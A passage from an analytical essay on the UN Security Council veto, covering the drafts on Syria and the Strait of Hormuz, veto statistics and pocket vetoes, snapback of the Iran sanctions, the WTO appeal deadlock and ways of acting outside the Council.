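Morocco led the next attempt, in January 2012, on behalf of the Arab League. Its first draft endorsed the League's plan for Syria in detail, including a call for Assad to hand his powers to his deputy. By the vote on 4 February, the sponsors had deleted those details and specified that nothing in the text authorised force. But the draft still "fully" supported the League's decision of 22 January, which included the call for a handover.

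This time thirteen members voted in favour, including India and South Africa, but China and Russia again vetoed the draft. Churkin said the text was unbalanced. Russia had wanted the Council to tell the opposition to dissociate itself from armed groups, and to link the army's withdrawal from cities to an end to those groups' attacks. Li said the draft put undue pressure on the government and prejudged the result of any dialogue. He also complained that the sponsors had forced a vote while members were still consulting.

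In April 2012, China and Russia joined the rest of the Council in adopting Resolutions 2042 and 2043 on Syria, which sent up to 300 unarmed observers to monitor a ceasefire. Those texts imposed no sanctions and did not say who should govern. In July, Western members proposed renewing the observers' mandate under Chapter VII, with a threat of sanctions if the government did not withdraw its heavy weapons from towns within ten days. China and Russia also vetoed that proposal. They would evidently accept monitoring but not pressure on Assad. This again fits a model with several issues better than one with a single scale of strength.

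The vetoes of October and February still look odd in the simplest version of the model, because the final drafts were very weak and a veto holder should accept a weak text if its ideal strength is even slightly above zero. One explanation, suggested by the Libya case, is that veto holders judge a text's strength by what they expect other states to do with it, which may be much more than the words require.

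Suppose a veto holder prefers 1 and the draft, as written, is exactly 1. Having no text would leave it 1 point from its ideal, and the embarrassment of a veto is worth another point, so blocking costs it 2. But it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that others will use the text as cover for action at 8, which is 7 points from its ideal. Its expected cost of letting the draft through is

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 7 = 2.1.

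A state with a veto will block a text that matches its own preference exactly if it objects to what it expects to happen afterwards. Further cuts to the wording will help only if they change that expectation. It is hard to tell whether Russia feared a second Libya or found this a convenient argument for protecting an ally, because it would have said the same in either case.

### The Strait of Hormuz: from "all necessary means" to "strongly encourages"

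After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran began attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the oil the world consumes. Bahrain, an elected member of the Security Council, circulated a draft on 21 March with backing from the other Gulf states and Jordan. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) traces the draft through six revisions.

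The first draft invoked Chapter VII and authorised states to use "all necessary means" to keep the strait open. It covered waters "in and around" the strait, had no end date, and said the Council was ready to impose targeted sanctions on anyone who interfered with shipping. China and Russia rejected the whole approach, while some European members wanted tighter limits on the use of force.

Bahrain then gave way in stages:

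- The third revision dropped the reference to Chapter VII but kept the authorisation of force and the finding that Iran's actions threatened international peace.
- The fourth narrowed the area to the strait and adjacent waters and set a time limit of at least six months.
- A later version, following a French suggestion, authorised only "all defensive means necessary".
- The final text authorised nothing. It "strongly encourages" interested states to coordinate defensive efforts, including escorts for merchant ships.

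The sanctions clause also weakened after proposals from Colombia and the United Kingdom, and eventually expressed only a readiness to consider "further measures, as appropriate". PBS's *Russia and China veto watered down UN resolution* reported that the area had shrunk to the strait alone by the end. The time limit also disappeared because there was no longer an authorisation to limit.

The final draft kept a few firm clauses. It demanded that Iran immediately stop attacking merchant ships, found a threat to the peace, and asked the Secretary-General for a report every thirty days. The first draft had permitted states sending warships to act, but had not required them to. The final draft removed that permission and only urged them to act.

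On 7 April, eleven members voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and Colombia and Pakistan abstained. Colombia abstained although some of its proposals had gone into the text.

France's behaviour supports the model. France, which holds a veto, had joined China and Russia in breaking silence, meaning that they objected before the deadline after which members would have treated the draft as agreed. It wanted any use of force to be strictly defensive, and it voted yes once Bahrain had conceded enough. Some of the wording that replaced the authorisation came from France's own draft, which it had shown to a few members in March. As the drafter, Bahrain had much less control than a drafter who can make a final offer has in the model.

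But satisfying France was not enough to pass the text, because in the model the limit depends on the least willing veto holder. After the vote, China and Russia said other states could read the draft as legitimising force without clear limits, citing the escorts in particular. They also said it did not address the causes of the crisis, which they traced to the American and Israeli attacks, and might increase tensions.

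China and Russia's complaint about causes cannot fully explain their opposition to the April draft. In March, they had let Resolution 2817, on Iran's strikes against its neighbours, pass even though it did not condemn the attacks on Iran either. Only the April draft encouraged naval operations, so their objection about force probably mattered more. As with Syria, they apparently worried about how other governments might use the wording, and each round of cuts did little to address that.

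The case fits the prediction about outside options less well. Governments can escort their own merchant ships without the Council's approval, and the final draft gave them no new legal powers. If escorts were going to happen anyway, China and Russia had little to gain by blocking a text that merely encouraged them, and a veto would annoy the Gulf states, with which both have close ties. China and Russia may have doubted that the escorts would happen. Trump had called for a naval coalition, but several American allies had said that they would not take part in operations to reopen the strait, and France was considering a mission only for after the fighting had eased. A Council resolution might have made it easier for those governments to join, which would have given China and Russia a reason to veto even a text without legal force.

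## What counts of vetoes and resolutions can and cannot show

Successive drafts survive for only a few negotiations, but the Security Council's public votes are on record back to 1946. Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes through the end of 2025, on 264 draft resolutions and amendments. There are more vetoes than vetoed texts because two or three permanent members sometimes veto the same text.

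| Permanent member | Vetoes through 2025 | Known vetoes, January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 155 | 3 |
| United States | 94 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 21 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

The figures through 2025 total 318. The other two vetoes came in 1953 and 1996, in private meetings about choosing a Secretary-General. The official summaries did not name the states that cast them, but the Soviet Union later acknowledged the 1953 veto and the United States acknowledged the 1996 one.

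China and Russia vetoed the Hormuz draft in April 2026. On 17 September they vetoed an American draft that would have extended UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran, although eleven members voted for it (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Russia alone vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara on 30 October, according to The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto*. That makes at least five vetoes on three drafts in 2026. There may have been more, since Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) also mentions vetoes of attempts to end the war with Iran, which could mean the April draft or another one.

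| Period | Vetoes | Texts blocked | Vetoes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1989 | 233 | 193 | 5.3 |
| 1990–2014 | 36 | 30 | 1.4 |
| 2015–2024 | 47 | 37 | 4.7 |
| 2025 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2026, to October | at least 5 | at least 3 | – |

The figures for 1946 to 1989 are Security Council Report's totals minus the later years. The Soviet Union cast about half of the 233 vetoes in that period, 37 of them to keep applicants out of the UN. Security Council Report counts only 96 Soviet vetoes during the Cold War, but the other permanent members cast far too few to account for the other 137. A table that Gruenberg takes from the scholar David Malone lists 114 Soviet vetoes by 1986, which fits the total much better.

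The United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and has used the power more than any other member since, most often to protect Israel. France and the United Kingdom last cast vetoes in December 1989, when they joined the United States in stopping the Council from condemning the American invasion of Panama. Three quarters of the vetoes that the People's Republic of China cast through 2025 date from 2007 or later, and it cast all of those together with Russia.

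### What goes into the count

The UK Government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council 1946-2015* (2015) counts a permanent member's vote against a draft as a veto only if the draft otherwise has enough support to pass. On 30 October 2026, for example, the United States voted against Russia's rival draft on Western Sahara, but only three members supported the draft, so the American vote does not count as a veto.

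A count of vetoes can also include the same question several times. The British list records two Soviet vetoes of the proposed inquiry on Czechoslovakia in 1948, because the Soviet Union used the double veto. It records three of Italy's application to join the UN between August 1947 and April 1948 alone. Between 1974 and 1981, the United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia. This adds thirty vetoes to the total, although one of the three votes would have been enough to block each draft.

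Sorting vetoes by subject can hide the reason for them. In January 1997 China vetoed a plan to send military observers to Guatemala because Guatemala had let Taiwan take part in signing its peace agreement. China had no particular objection to the observers themselves.

### Fewer new sanctions regimes

A sanctions regime is the set of measures the Council applies to one country, group or conflict. Ungar's analysis for the International Crisis Group, *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions*, counts two new regimes during the Cold War, eleven in the 1990s and four in the decade to about 2024. Fourteen were active when she wrote.

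In the 1990s, permanent members of the Security Council blocked ten drafts, the fewest of any decade, and the Council created eleven sanctions regimes. In the ten years to 2024, they blocked 37 drafts and the Council created four regimes. Rivalry between the great powers could have caused both the rise in vetoes and the fall in new regimes. Governments that distrust each other veto more often, and they also disagree more about whom to punish, which would make sanctions harder to agree under any voting rule.

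Elected members have contributed to the decline too. Ungar writes that the Council's three African members have become more willing to challenge sanctions on their continent. In May 2024 they, along with China, Russia and Guyana, abstained on renewing the measures on Libya and South Sudan. Both renewals passed with nine votes, the minimum, so losing one more vote would have ended the sanctions without a veto.

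The number of sanctions regimes is also a poor guide to their strength. The near-total embargo on Iraq in 1990 and the 2022 sanctions on Haitian gangs and their backers each count as one regime. North Korea has counted as one since 2006, so the total did not change when the Council banned its coal exports and made cargo inspections compulsory. After the embargo on Iraq caused widespread hunger, the Council moved to targeted sanctions, so a new regime in 2020 would typically have demanded less of other states than one in 1990.

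### How the largest effect can leave no vetoes

A pocket veto doesn't show up in these counts because it works before the vote. The earlier bargaining model shows how misleading the counts can be. Suppose that in each of ten disputes, the drafter wants sanctions of strength 9 on the scale from 0 to 10. The veto holder accepts anything up to twice the strength it prefers.

| Veto holder prefers | What the drafter does | Resolutions | Vetoes | Average strength over ten disputes |
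|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Proposes 9 every time | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | Foresees the limit and proposes 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | Proposes 2 six times, but misjudges the limit and proposes 4 the other four times | 6 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 0 | Foresees the limit and proposes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The veto has no effect when the veto holder prefers a strength of 5, and it prevents all sanctions when the veto holder prefers 0. Nobody casts a veto in either case, so a count of vetoes cannot distinguish them. Counting resolutions as well would distinguish them, but it would not separate ten resolutions at strength 9 from ten at strength 2.

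In the example, vetoes occur only when the drafter makes mistakes. If the drafter learned from those mistakes, vetoes would fall from four to zero, while average strength would rise only from 1.2 to 2. This is a selection problem, because the drafts that reach a vote are not a fair sample of what governments wanted to propose.

The rise in vetoes since 2015 is hard to interpret. Permanent members may object to more than they used to, or drafters may have become worse at predicting what they will accept. Some sponsors may also want a veto. Russia's representative told the General Assembly in July 2022 that vetoes often result from "a tactical struggle in the Council" and a wish to make an opponent look bad. Russia has cast the most vetoes and so has an interest in this view, but it does help explain why the United States forced a vote on North Korea in May 2022, after six weeks of clear opposition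 from China and Russia.

In his history of the Cold War, Gruenberg lists the Vietnam War among the conflicts that the Council failed to address, and writes that the superpowers vetoed resolutions on all of them. But the United States cast its first veto in 1970, five years after it sent combat troops to Vietnam. If American power kept the war off the Council's agenda before then, a count of American vetoes would not show it.

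A smaller case from 2023 is better documented. According to Ungar, Russia privately threatened to veto the renewal of sanctions on al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgency in Somalia, unless the United Kingdom deleted a brief reference to Eritrea. Similar wording had appeared every year since 2009 without strong Russian objections. Russia changed its position after Eritrea began siding with it in General Assembly votes on Ukraine. The Council adopted sanctions on al-Shabaab that year, so anyone counting vetoes and resolutions would find a resolution and no veto.

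The number of vetoes a member has cast is a poor measure of its influence. France has not cast a veto for more than 35 years, yet its objections helped to remove the authorisation of force from the Hormuz draft.

### Proposals for recording veto threats

Security Council Report proposes that an impartial think tank or university should document pocket vetoes systematically. This would mean talking to Council members regularly, because a draft normally becomes an official document only when its sponsors expect it to pass. For each case the researchers would ask:

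- whether anyone wrote a draft, and what it contained or would have contained;
- which permanent member made the threat;
- whether the threat was explicit, and whether it came in a closed meeting, in a private conversation or some other way;
- what exactly the member said, if it only hinted at a veto.

Where diplomats disagreed about whether a threat had occurred, the record would include both accounts.

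In 2012 Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland asked that any permanent member that cast or intended to cast a veto explain its reasons in a document for all UN members. They withdrew their draft resolution after the permanent members opposed it and the UN's top legal official advised that it would need the support of two thirds of all member states.

A register of veto threats would be useful, but diplomats would have reasons to mislead its compilers. A permanent member may deny a threat that embarrasses it, and a drafter may blame a threat for a weak text that it was happy with. The register would also miss cases in which a veto is so predictable that nobody writes a draft and the veto holder has no need to threaten anyone. In the example above, those are the cases where the veto holder prefers 0 and the veto has its largest effect. Asking governments what they would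 have proposed might recover some of these cases, though governments can easily claim afterwards that they wanted something bolder.

### Measuring the words instead

Another approach is to study the wording of adopted resolutions. Gruenberg examined all 1,794 that the Council had adopted by the end of 2007. Besides the verbs of instruction discussed earlier, he recorded words of feeling, ranked from "concerned" up to "censured". He then compared the wording used for different targets. His Cold War figures for two common words of criticism follow.

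| | South Africa | Israel | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolutions | 76 | 147 | 423 |
| Uses of "condemn" | 107 | 37 | 52 |
| Uses of "deplore" | 8 | 40 | 30 |

The Council used "condemn" about 1.4 times per resolution on South Africa and 0.25 times per resolution on Israel. Gruenberg attributes this difference to Israel having a permanent member willing to protect it consistently, which South Africa lacked. He suggests that the Council "deplored" Israel so often partly because this milder word was less likely to draw an American veto.

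That is plausible for Israel, but South Africa had protectors. The three Western permanent members had strong economic ties with it and blocked many attempts to punish it, including the ten drafts they vetoed together. They let the Council condemn South Africa repeatedly, but the only mandatory sanctions they accepted were the 1977 arms embargo. South Africa thus received the harshest language but fairly limited penalties, and some governments may have treated condemnation as a substitute for sanctions.

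Gruenberg's choice of cases is a weakness. He examined some events, such as the attacks on worshippers in Hebron in 1994 and at an Israeli hotel in 2002, precisely because the Council had described similar events in different words. Such pairs can show that a contrast exists, but not how common it is. Because he studied only adopted resolutions, he also could not see what a veto or the fear of one had removed.

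The most useful evidence on the veto in Gruenberg's paper concerns a change in American policy. In October 2003 John Negroponte, the American ambassador, set conditions for resolutions on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including a strong condemnation of terrorism. The United States would veto texts it considered unbalanced. Gruenberg dates the underlying policy to 2002 and finds five later resolutions that criticised Israel, all of which at least acknowledged its reasons for acting. The voting rule did not change when the policy did, so this fits the prediction that a text follows the veto holder's preferences. But five resolutions are not many, and the suicide bombings of those years may also have changed what other members wanted to say.

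A researcher could avoid judging tone by recording only whether a resolution invokes Chapter VII. Two people doing this would rarely disagree, and the result would reflect legal force more closely, but it would still miss most differences in strength. All seven North Korea resolutions compared earlier invoke Chapter VII, from the one that only requested cargo inspections to the one that required states to seize ships. The five-part scale used earlier would capture such differences, but it takes much longer to apply and requires more judgment.

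### Separating the veto from what members want

None of these counts or studies separates the effect of the veto from that of members' preferences. This is very hard to do within the Council because the same five seats have had the veto since 1946, so there is no period without it to use as a comparison.

Comparing organisations with different voting rules cannot easily isolate the effect of those rules because, as noted earlier, states choose their rules to fit the stakes. Blake and Payton's finding about security bodies concerns which rules states adopt, not how those rules affect decisions, so it does not solve this problem.

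The General Assembly is a closer comparison because it often considers the same crises as the Council and no member has a veto there. In November 2024 the United States vetoed a Council draft demanding an "immediate, unconditional and permanent" ceasefire in Gaza. The Assembly made the same demand three weeks later. It is fairly clear that the veto stopped the Council from adopting its draft, because the other fourteen members had voted for it. But the Assembly's vote is weaker evidence of what a Council without vetoes would do in general, because its demand was not binding and governments risked little by supporting it.

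## What happens when members do not agree: expiry, snapback and action without the veto holder

A veto blocks a decision, so its effect depends on what happens when no decision is made. Before April 2026 the Security Council had not authorised any naval operation in the Strait of Hormuz, and after the Chinese and Russian vetoes there was still no authorisation. Where a measure already exists, it may lapse on a set date unless members renew it, or continue until they vote to end it. Occasionally, a measure returns after members have lifted it. The rule for what happens without a decision determines who gains from a deadlock, because a veto preserves the outcome that rule produces.

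### Whom a deadlock helps

Suppose sanctions stand at 6 on the scale from 0 to 10. The drafter wants 9, a reluctant member prefers 2, and both have a veto. If the sanctions have no end date, each blocks the change the other wants and the sanctions stay at 6. If the sanctions lapse unless renewed, a failed vote leaves none in place, and the reluctant member will accept a renewal only up to 4. Now suppose members have lifted the sanctions, but a complaint brings them back unless the body votes otherwise. The drafter can block that vote, which returns the sanctions to 6.

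| If members take no decision, the sanctions | Result if the reluctant member prefers 2 | Result if it prefers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| continue | 6 | 6 |
| lapse | 4 | 0 |
| return after a complaint | 6 | 6 |

The 1990 embargo on Iraq had no end date. By the mid-1990s France and Russia wanted to ease it, but the United States and the United Kingdom could veto any resolution that lifted it, a power international lawyers call a reverse veto. The embargo lasted until May 2003, after the United States and the United Kingdom had invaded Iraq. Governments that disliked the experience began to insist on time limits. In May 2000 the Council imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, and it lapsed the following May.

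When a measure has an end date, a single permanent member can end it by vetoing its renewal, even if every other member supports it. The sanctions on Mali were due to expire at the end of August 2023. Thirteen members voted to renew them, Russia voted against, and the sanctions ended. If the sanctions had been open-ended, Russia would have needed nine votes and the consent of France, the United Kingdom and the United States to lift them.

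An expiry date also gives a veto holder leverage over the length of the next mandate. In July 2022 most of the Council wanted a one-year extension of its permission for UN aid convoys to enter north-west Syria without the government's consent. Russia wanted six months and vetoed the longer text. Four days later the Council agreed to six months, since the alternative was no permission at all. Security Council Report records that Denmark partly credited this deal to the united position of the ten elected members. But in July 2023 Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal that all ten supported, and the permission lapsed.

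### The end of the North Korea panel

The UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that investigated breaches of them needed a new mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. The mandate expired on 30 April, the trade journal WorldECR (2024) reported. The veto let Russia end the panel's checks on whether states were applying the sanctions, although other permanent members would have blocked any attempt to lift them.

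Before the vote, Russia had asked the Council to make the sanctions themselves subject to annual renewal, which would in effect have changed the default from continuation to expiry. Accepting would have saved the panel for a year, but Russia could then have ended all the sanctions, including the coal ban and the oil caps, by vetoing their renewal in 2025. Governments that wanted the sanctions to last had much less to lose by letting the panel end.

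### How snapback works

Drafters can also write a default rule that favours strong measures. Iran's 2015 nuclear agreement with six powers and the European Union, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, traded limits on Iran's nuclear programme for relief from sanctions. The United States and its European allies wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so. Resolution 2231, with which the Council endorsed the agreement, therefore contains a procedure known as snapback:

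1. A state that participates in the agreement notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" by another. Nobody else has to agree.
2. Any Council member may then submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on the draft within thirty days of the notification. The draft needs nine votes and no veto, like any other substantive resolution.
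4. If the Council has not adopted it by the end of the thirtieth day, six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight GMT.

Under this procedure, members vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can restore them by vetoing the draft, but one that opposes them cannot use its veto to stop their return.

Russia and China conceded a lot by accepting this, presumably because the sanctions were being lifted straight away and the procedure had a time limit. Resolution 2231 and its snapback procedure were to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement's formal adoption, unless the sanctions had already returned.

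The United States was the first to try the procedure. Donald Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement in 2018, but in August 2020 his administration notified the Council that Iran was in breach, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the fifteen members objected that a state could not leave an agreement and keep its rights under it. The Council's president took no action, and no draft came to a vote. Thirty days after the notification, the United States declared that the sanctions were back, but hardly any other government applied them. Although snapback needs no majority, it still depends on others accepting the notification as valid.

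### Iran, August and September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom were still participants when they sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. A notification after mid-September would have been too late to take effect before the October deadline. Russia was also due to preside over the Council in October, and the old disputes over the double veto had shown that a president's rulings can matter. The three governments offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran gave inspectors full access, resumed negotiations and accounted for its enriched uranium. An unnamed diplomat told AFP that Iran had not offered the flexibility they wanted, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran sanctions look set to return as last-ditch UN push fails* (2025).

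On 19 September the Council voted on the draft to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and two abstained. A week later China and Russia proposed a delay until 18 April 2026 to allow more talks, and the result was again four in favour and nine against. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

Three permanent members voted against both drafts, but none of those votes counts as a veto because neither draft came near nine votes in favour. The outcome therefore does not show what would have happened if most of the Council had wanted to keep the sanctions lifted. France, the United Kingdom or the United States could then have restored them alone, and many more governments might have refused to apply them. The default rule still had a considerable effect, because the same nine governments could not have imposed any sanctions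 on Iran by an ordinary resolution, which China and Russia would have vetoed.

### The legal objections

Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions came back. One of their arguments is that the Europeans had no right to trigger snapback because they had broken the agreement by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift in 2023. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that a party that does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, used that passage against the American attempt to trigger snapback in 2020. The argument is not frivolous when applied to the Europeans, but it is weaker, because they had stayed in the agreement and kept their sanctions in response to Iranian breaches.

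A related objection is that the three governments skipped the agreement's own dispute procedure. They reply that they started it in January 2020. The wording of Resolution 2231 favours them, because a participant only has to believe there has been significant non-performance.

Russia and China now object most often that Resolution 2231 has expired. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), the Russian delegation said that the resolution had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. But under paragraph 9, the resolution does not expire if the sanctions have already returned. The argument therefore works only if the notification was invalid, so it depends on the earlier objections.

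No court has ruled on any of this, though the General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for a non-binding opinion. Each government follows its own reading. Daily Excelsior's *G7 countries call on Iran to resume cooperation with IAEA* reports that the G7, made up of Japan and six Western countries, committed in November 2026 to carrying out the restored sanctions. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026) reports that Iran objected in a letter of 2 December that the Secretary-General no longer had any mandate even to report on the resolution.

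### Sanctions without monitors

The return of the old resolutions also revived two bodies meant to supervise them, the sanctions committee of 2006 and a panel of experts like the one on North Korea, but neither has functioned since.

A sanctions committee decides by consensus, so every Council member, including the ten elected ones, can veto its decisions. It also needs a chair, and the Council's members choose the chairs of all such committees by agreement. The National, an Emirati newspaper, reported that by September 2026 they had still not agreed on that year's chairs, which left the Iran committee unable to do any work. Diplomats told the paper that China and Russia had also rejected eight candidates UN officials proposed for the panel in April.

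The panel's revived mandate was to last only until 26 September 2026. The sanctions had returned without a vote and had no end date, but the panel needed a resolution to continue, and China and Russia vetoed it on 17 September. Somalia and Pakistan abstained. Russia had first objected to the meeting's agenda, a procedural matter that no permanent member can block.

The veto changed less on the day than Jennifer Locetta, the American representative, suggested when she said the Council had lost its "principal source of impartial, evidence-based reporting on sanctions violations". According to *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by NDTV, members had never approved any experts, so the panel had not reported on anything. China and Russia had blocked it for a year without casting a recorded veto. They may have vetoed the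 renewal mainly for legal reasons, because a new resolution extending the panel would have implied that the sanctions were in force after the date on which the two countries say everything expired.

In FCDO's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, Britain's ambassador told the General Assembly that the panel supervising the sanctions would no longer operate, but that the sanctions remained "fully in force" and bound every member state. On the five-part scale used earlier, the returned sanctions on Iran would score only 1 for obligation, because two permanent members and Iran dispute their legal force. For other states' trade with Iran, they score 0 for delegation, since each government now judges its own conduct.

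### The same weakness at the World Trade Organization

The WTO's members also reversed a default rule but left in place a veto over appointing the people who had to make it work. Since 1995, a panel's report has been adopted unless every member agrees to reject it, a rule known as reverse consensus. A losing government can therefore no longer block a ruling, and adoption is practically certain because the winning government would have to agree to reject a ruling in its own favor.

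A government that loses may appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. The WTO appoints the judges to four-year terms by ordinary consensus. From 2017 the United States refused to agree to any new appointment. It complained that the judges were exceeding their powers, for example by deciding points that nobody had raised and treating their own past reports as precedents. As terms ran out, the number of judges fell, and by December 2019 only one was left.

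This brought back the old veto over rulings. WTO members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to a body with no judges and leave the case there indefinitely. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did the same in January 2023 after losing several cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs.

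Some members, including the European Union and China, set up their own appeal arbitration in 2020. Its awards are binding only in disputes between governments that have joined, and the United States has not joined.

Removing a veto over decisions is therefore not enough if one member can still block the appointment of the people who carry them out. Drafters could have applied the same default rule to appointments, so that the Secretary-General's candidates for an expert panel took office unless the Council voted against them, or a judge stayed on until members chose a successor. A government determined to block would probably look for another way to do so, such as through the budget, but it would have to act more openly.

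### The General Assembly under Uniting for Peace

States can try to act elsewhere when a veto blocks a measure they support. The oldest way to do this within the UN is the General Assembly's Uniting for Peace resolution, adopted in November 1950, after the Soviet delegate had returned to the Security Council and could again block decisions on Korea. The resolution lets the Assembly take up a crisis when disagreement among the permanent members has stopped the Council from acting. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

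The Council can refer a crisis to the Assembly by any nine votes, because the referral is procedural and cannot be vetoed. Russia voted against the referral on Ukraine in February 2022 but could not stop it. The Assembly can also call an emergency session by a majority, though its recommendations need two thirds of those present and voting. Security Council Report counts eight referrals by the Council, with none between 1982 and 2022. The Assembly has recommended force through the procedure only once, in February 1951, when it asked states to assist the UN action in Korea that the Council had already supported. Scholars disagree about whether that recommendation added anything to the Council's decisions.

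The Assembly has 193 members, far more than the Council, but it cannot oblige any of them to impose sanctions. In November 1962 it asked all members to break off diplomatic relations with South Africa and boycott its goods. South Africa's main Western trading partners kept trading with it. They accepted a legal duty to impose sanctions only in 1977, when the Council adopted an arms embargo.

Assembly resolutions can still have practical effects when states or institutions choose to act on them. In November 2022 the Assembly recommended an international register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine, and six months later the Council of Europe, a regional organisation separate from the EU, created one in The Hague. The Assembly can also set up its own bodies. In December 2016, after repeated vetoes on Syria, it established an office to collect evidence of serious crimes there for later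 trials. It did this without using Uniting for Peace, which the lawyer Larry D. Johnson considers largely unnecessary now that the Assembly meets all year and routinely discusses matters before the Security Council.

Judging by the Syrian office, the Assembly could also appoint experts to monitor sanctions. Unlike a coalition's monitors, they would have a UN mandate, and no permanent member could veto its renewal. But no state would have to let them in, they would not report to the sanctions committee, and the Assembly would need a majority and funding.

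### A debate after every veto

Since April 2022 the Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. Liechtenstein led the campaign for this rule, and 83 states co-sponsored it, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Security Council Report points out that these three countries gave up little by supporting it, because France and the United Kingdom had not cast a veto since 1989 and the Assembly already discussed Israel, the subject of most American vetoes, in an emergency session.

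The permanent member may speak first but does not have to explain its veto, although every member that has cast one under the rule has chosen to. The Assembly held thirteen such meetings through 2025, none of which could overturn a veto or require a vote. Oona Hathaway and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, propose a standing working group so that the Assembly is ready to adopt a resolution at each meeting. Security Council Report questions whether this would just add bureaucracy to something that enterprising governments already do.

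There is little sign that the debates deter vetoes. In 2024, two years after the rule began, permanent members vetoed seven drafts, the most since 1986. A government may have decided against some other veto because it did not want to defend it in public, but nobody outside that government would know.

The debates do give the losing side an audience. On 1 October 2026 Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, used the debate on Iran to announce that Washington would seek an independent multinational panel to monitor the sanctions. "Blocking UN monitors must not block scrutiny," he said, as The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reported.

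### Promises not to use the veto

Two pledges from 2015 ask states not to block Security Council action against mass atrocities. France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members agree not to use the veto in such cases. By March 2026, 107 states supported the proposal, but France was the only permanent member to do so. A code of conduct from a group of smaller states applies to elected Council members as well as permanent ones. The 130 UN members that support it promise not to vote against a "credible" draft to prevent or stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. France and the United Kingdom have signed the code, and the United Kingdom had insisted on the word "credible".

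Neither pledge is legally binding, and the permanent members that have used the veto this century have joined neither. Both pledges are also narrow, and would not normally cover a vote on North Korea's oil imports or on a panel of experts for Iran.

Even a binding rule can fade if nobody enforces it, as happened to the Charter's requirement that a party to a dispute abstain on proposals for settling it. Security Council Report cites eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, by India, the United Kingdom and Egypt, and a scholar's count of sixteen failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. In a rare later case of compliance, Argentina cited the rule in June 1960 when it did not vote on a complaint about Israel's capture of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann in Argentina. Reviving the rule would not affect votes on sanctions.

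### Monitoring by a coalition

After the UN panel on North Korea closed, eleven governments founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to replace it. The founders were South Korea, the United States, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and five European countries. The team monitors the UN's sanctions, which are still legally binding because Russia cannot repeal the Council resolutions that impose them. Russia also cannot block the monitoring, since the team works for the coalition.

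The UN panel had included Russian and Chinese experts, and its reports went to a committee on which both countries could stop publication. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025), an analysis from a website that specialises in North Korea, therefore predicted, correctly, that the new team would say more about Russian and Chinese breaches. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the team's third report, estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working abroad, nearly all of them in China and Russia, although states should have sent them home by the end of 2019. They earned North Korea between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The report also accuses the Russian government of disguising workers as students and describes North Koreans building military drones in Russian factories, findings that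 Russia would probably have stopped a UN committee from publishing.

The wide range of the estimate reflects the team's dependence on its members' own information and on public sources. Before publishing, the team told 35 countries what it had found and gave them a chance to respond, which makes up for some of the lost access but does not replace the disagreement inside the old panel. According to 38 North, Russian and Chinese members forced the others to defend their findings, which was inconvenient but strengthened the findings that survived. The new team's members have similar interests, and 38 North warns that they may use accusations as a political weapon or, conversely, go easy on China because they trade with it.

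North Korea has dismissed the labour report as a fabrication (Lee, 2026, *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*), and would probably have said the same of a UN report. The opinion of neutral governments matters more, and the lack of a UN mandate may hurt the team's standing with them. Former members of the UN panel expected "legitimacy problems", according to WTTL's *"Multilateral" DPRK Sanctions Monitor Planned*. 38 North thinks many neutral governments will ignore the team's requests, but that multinational companies will take notice because they fear losing access to Western banks.

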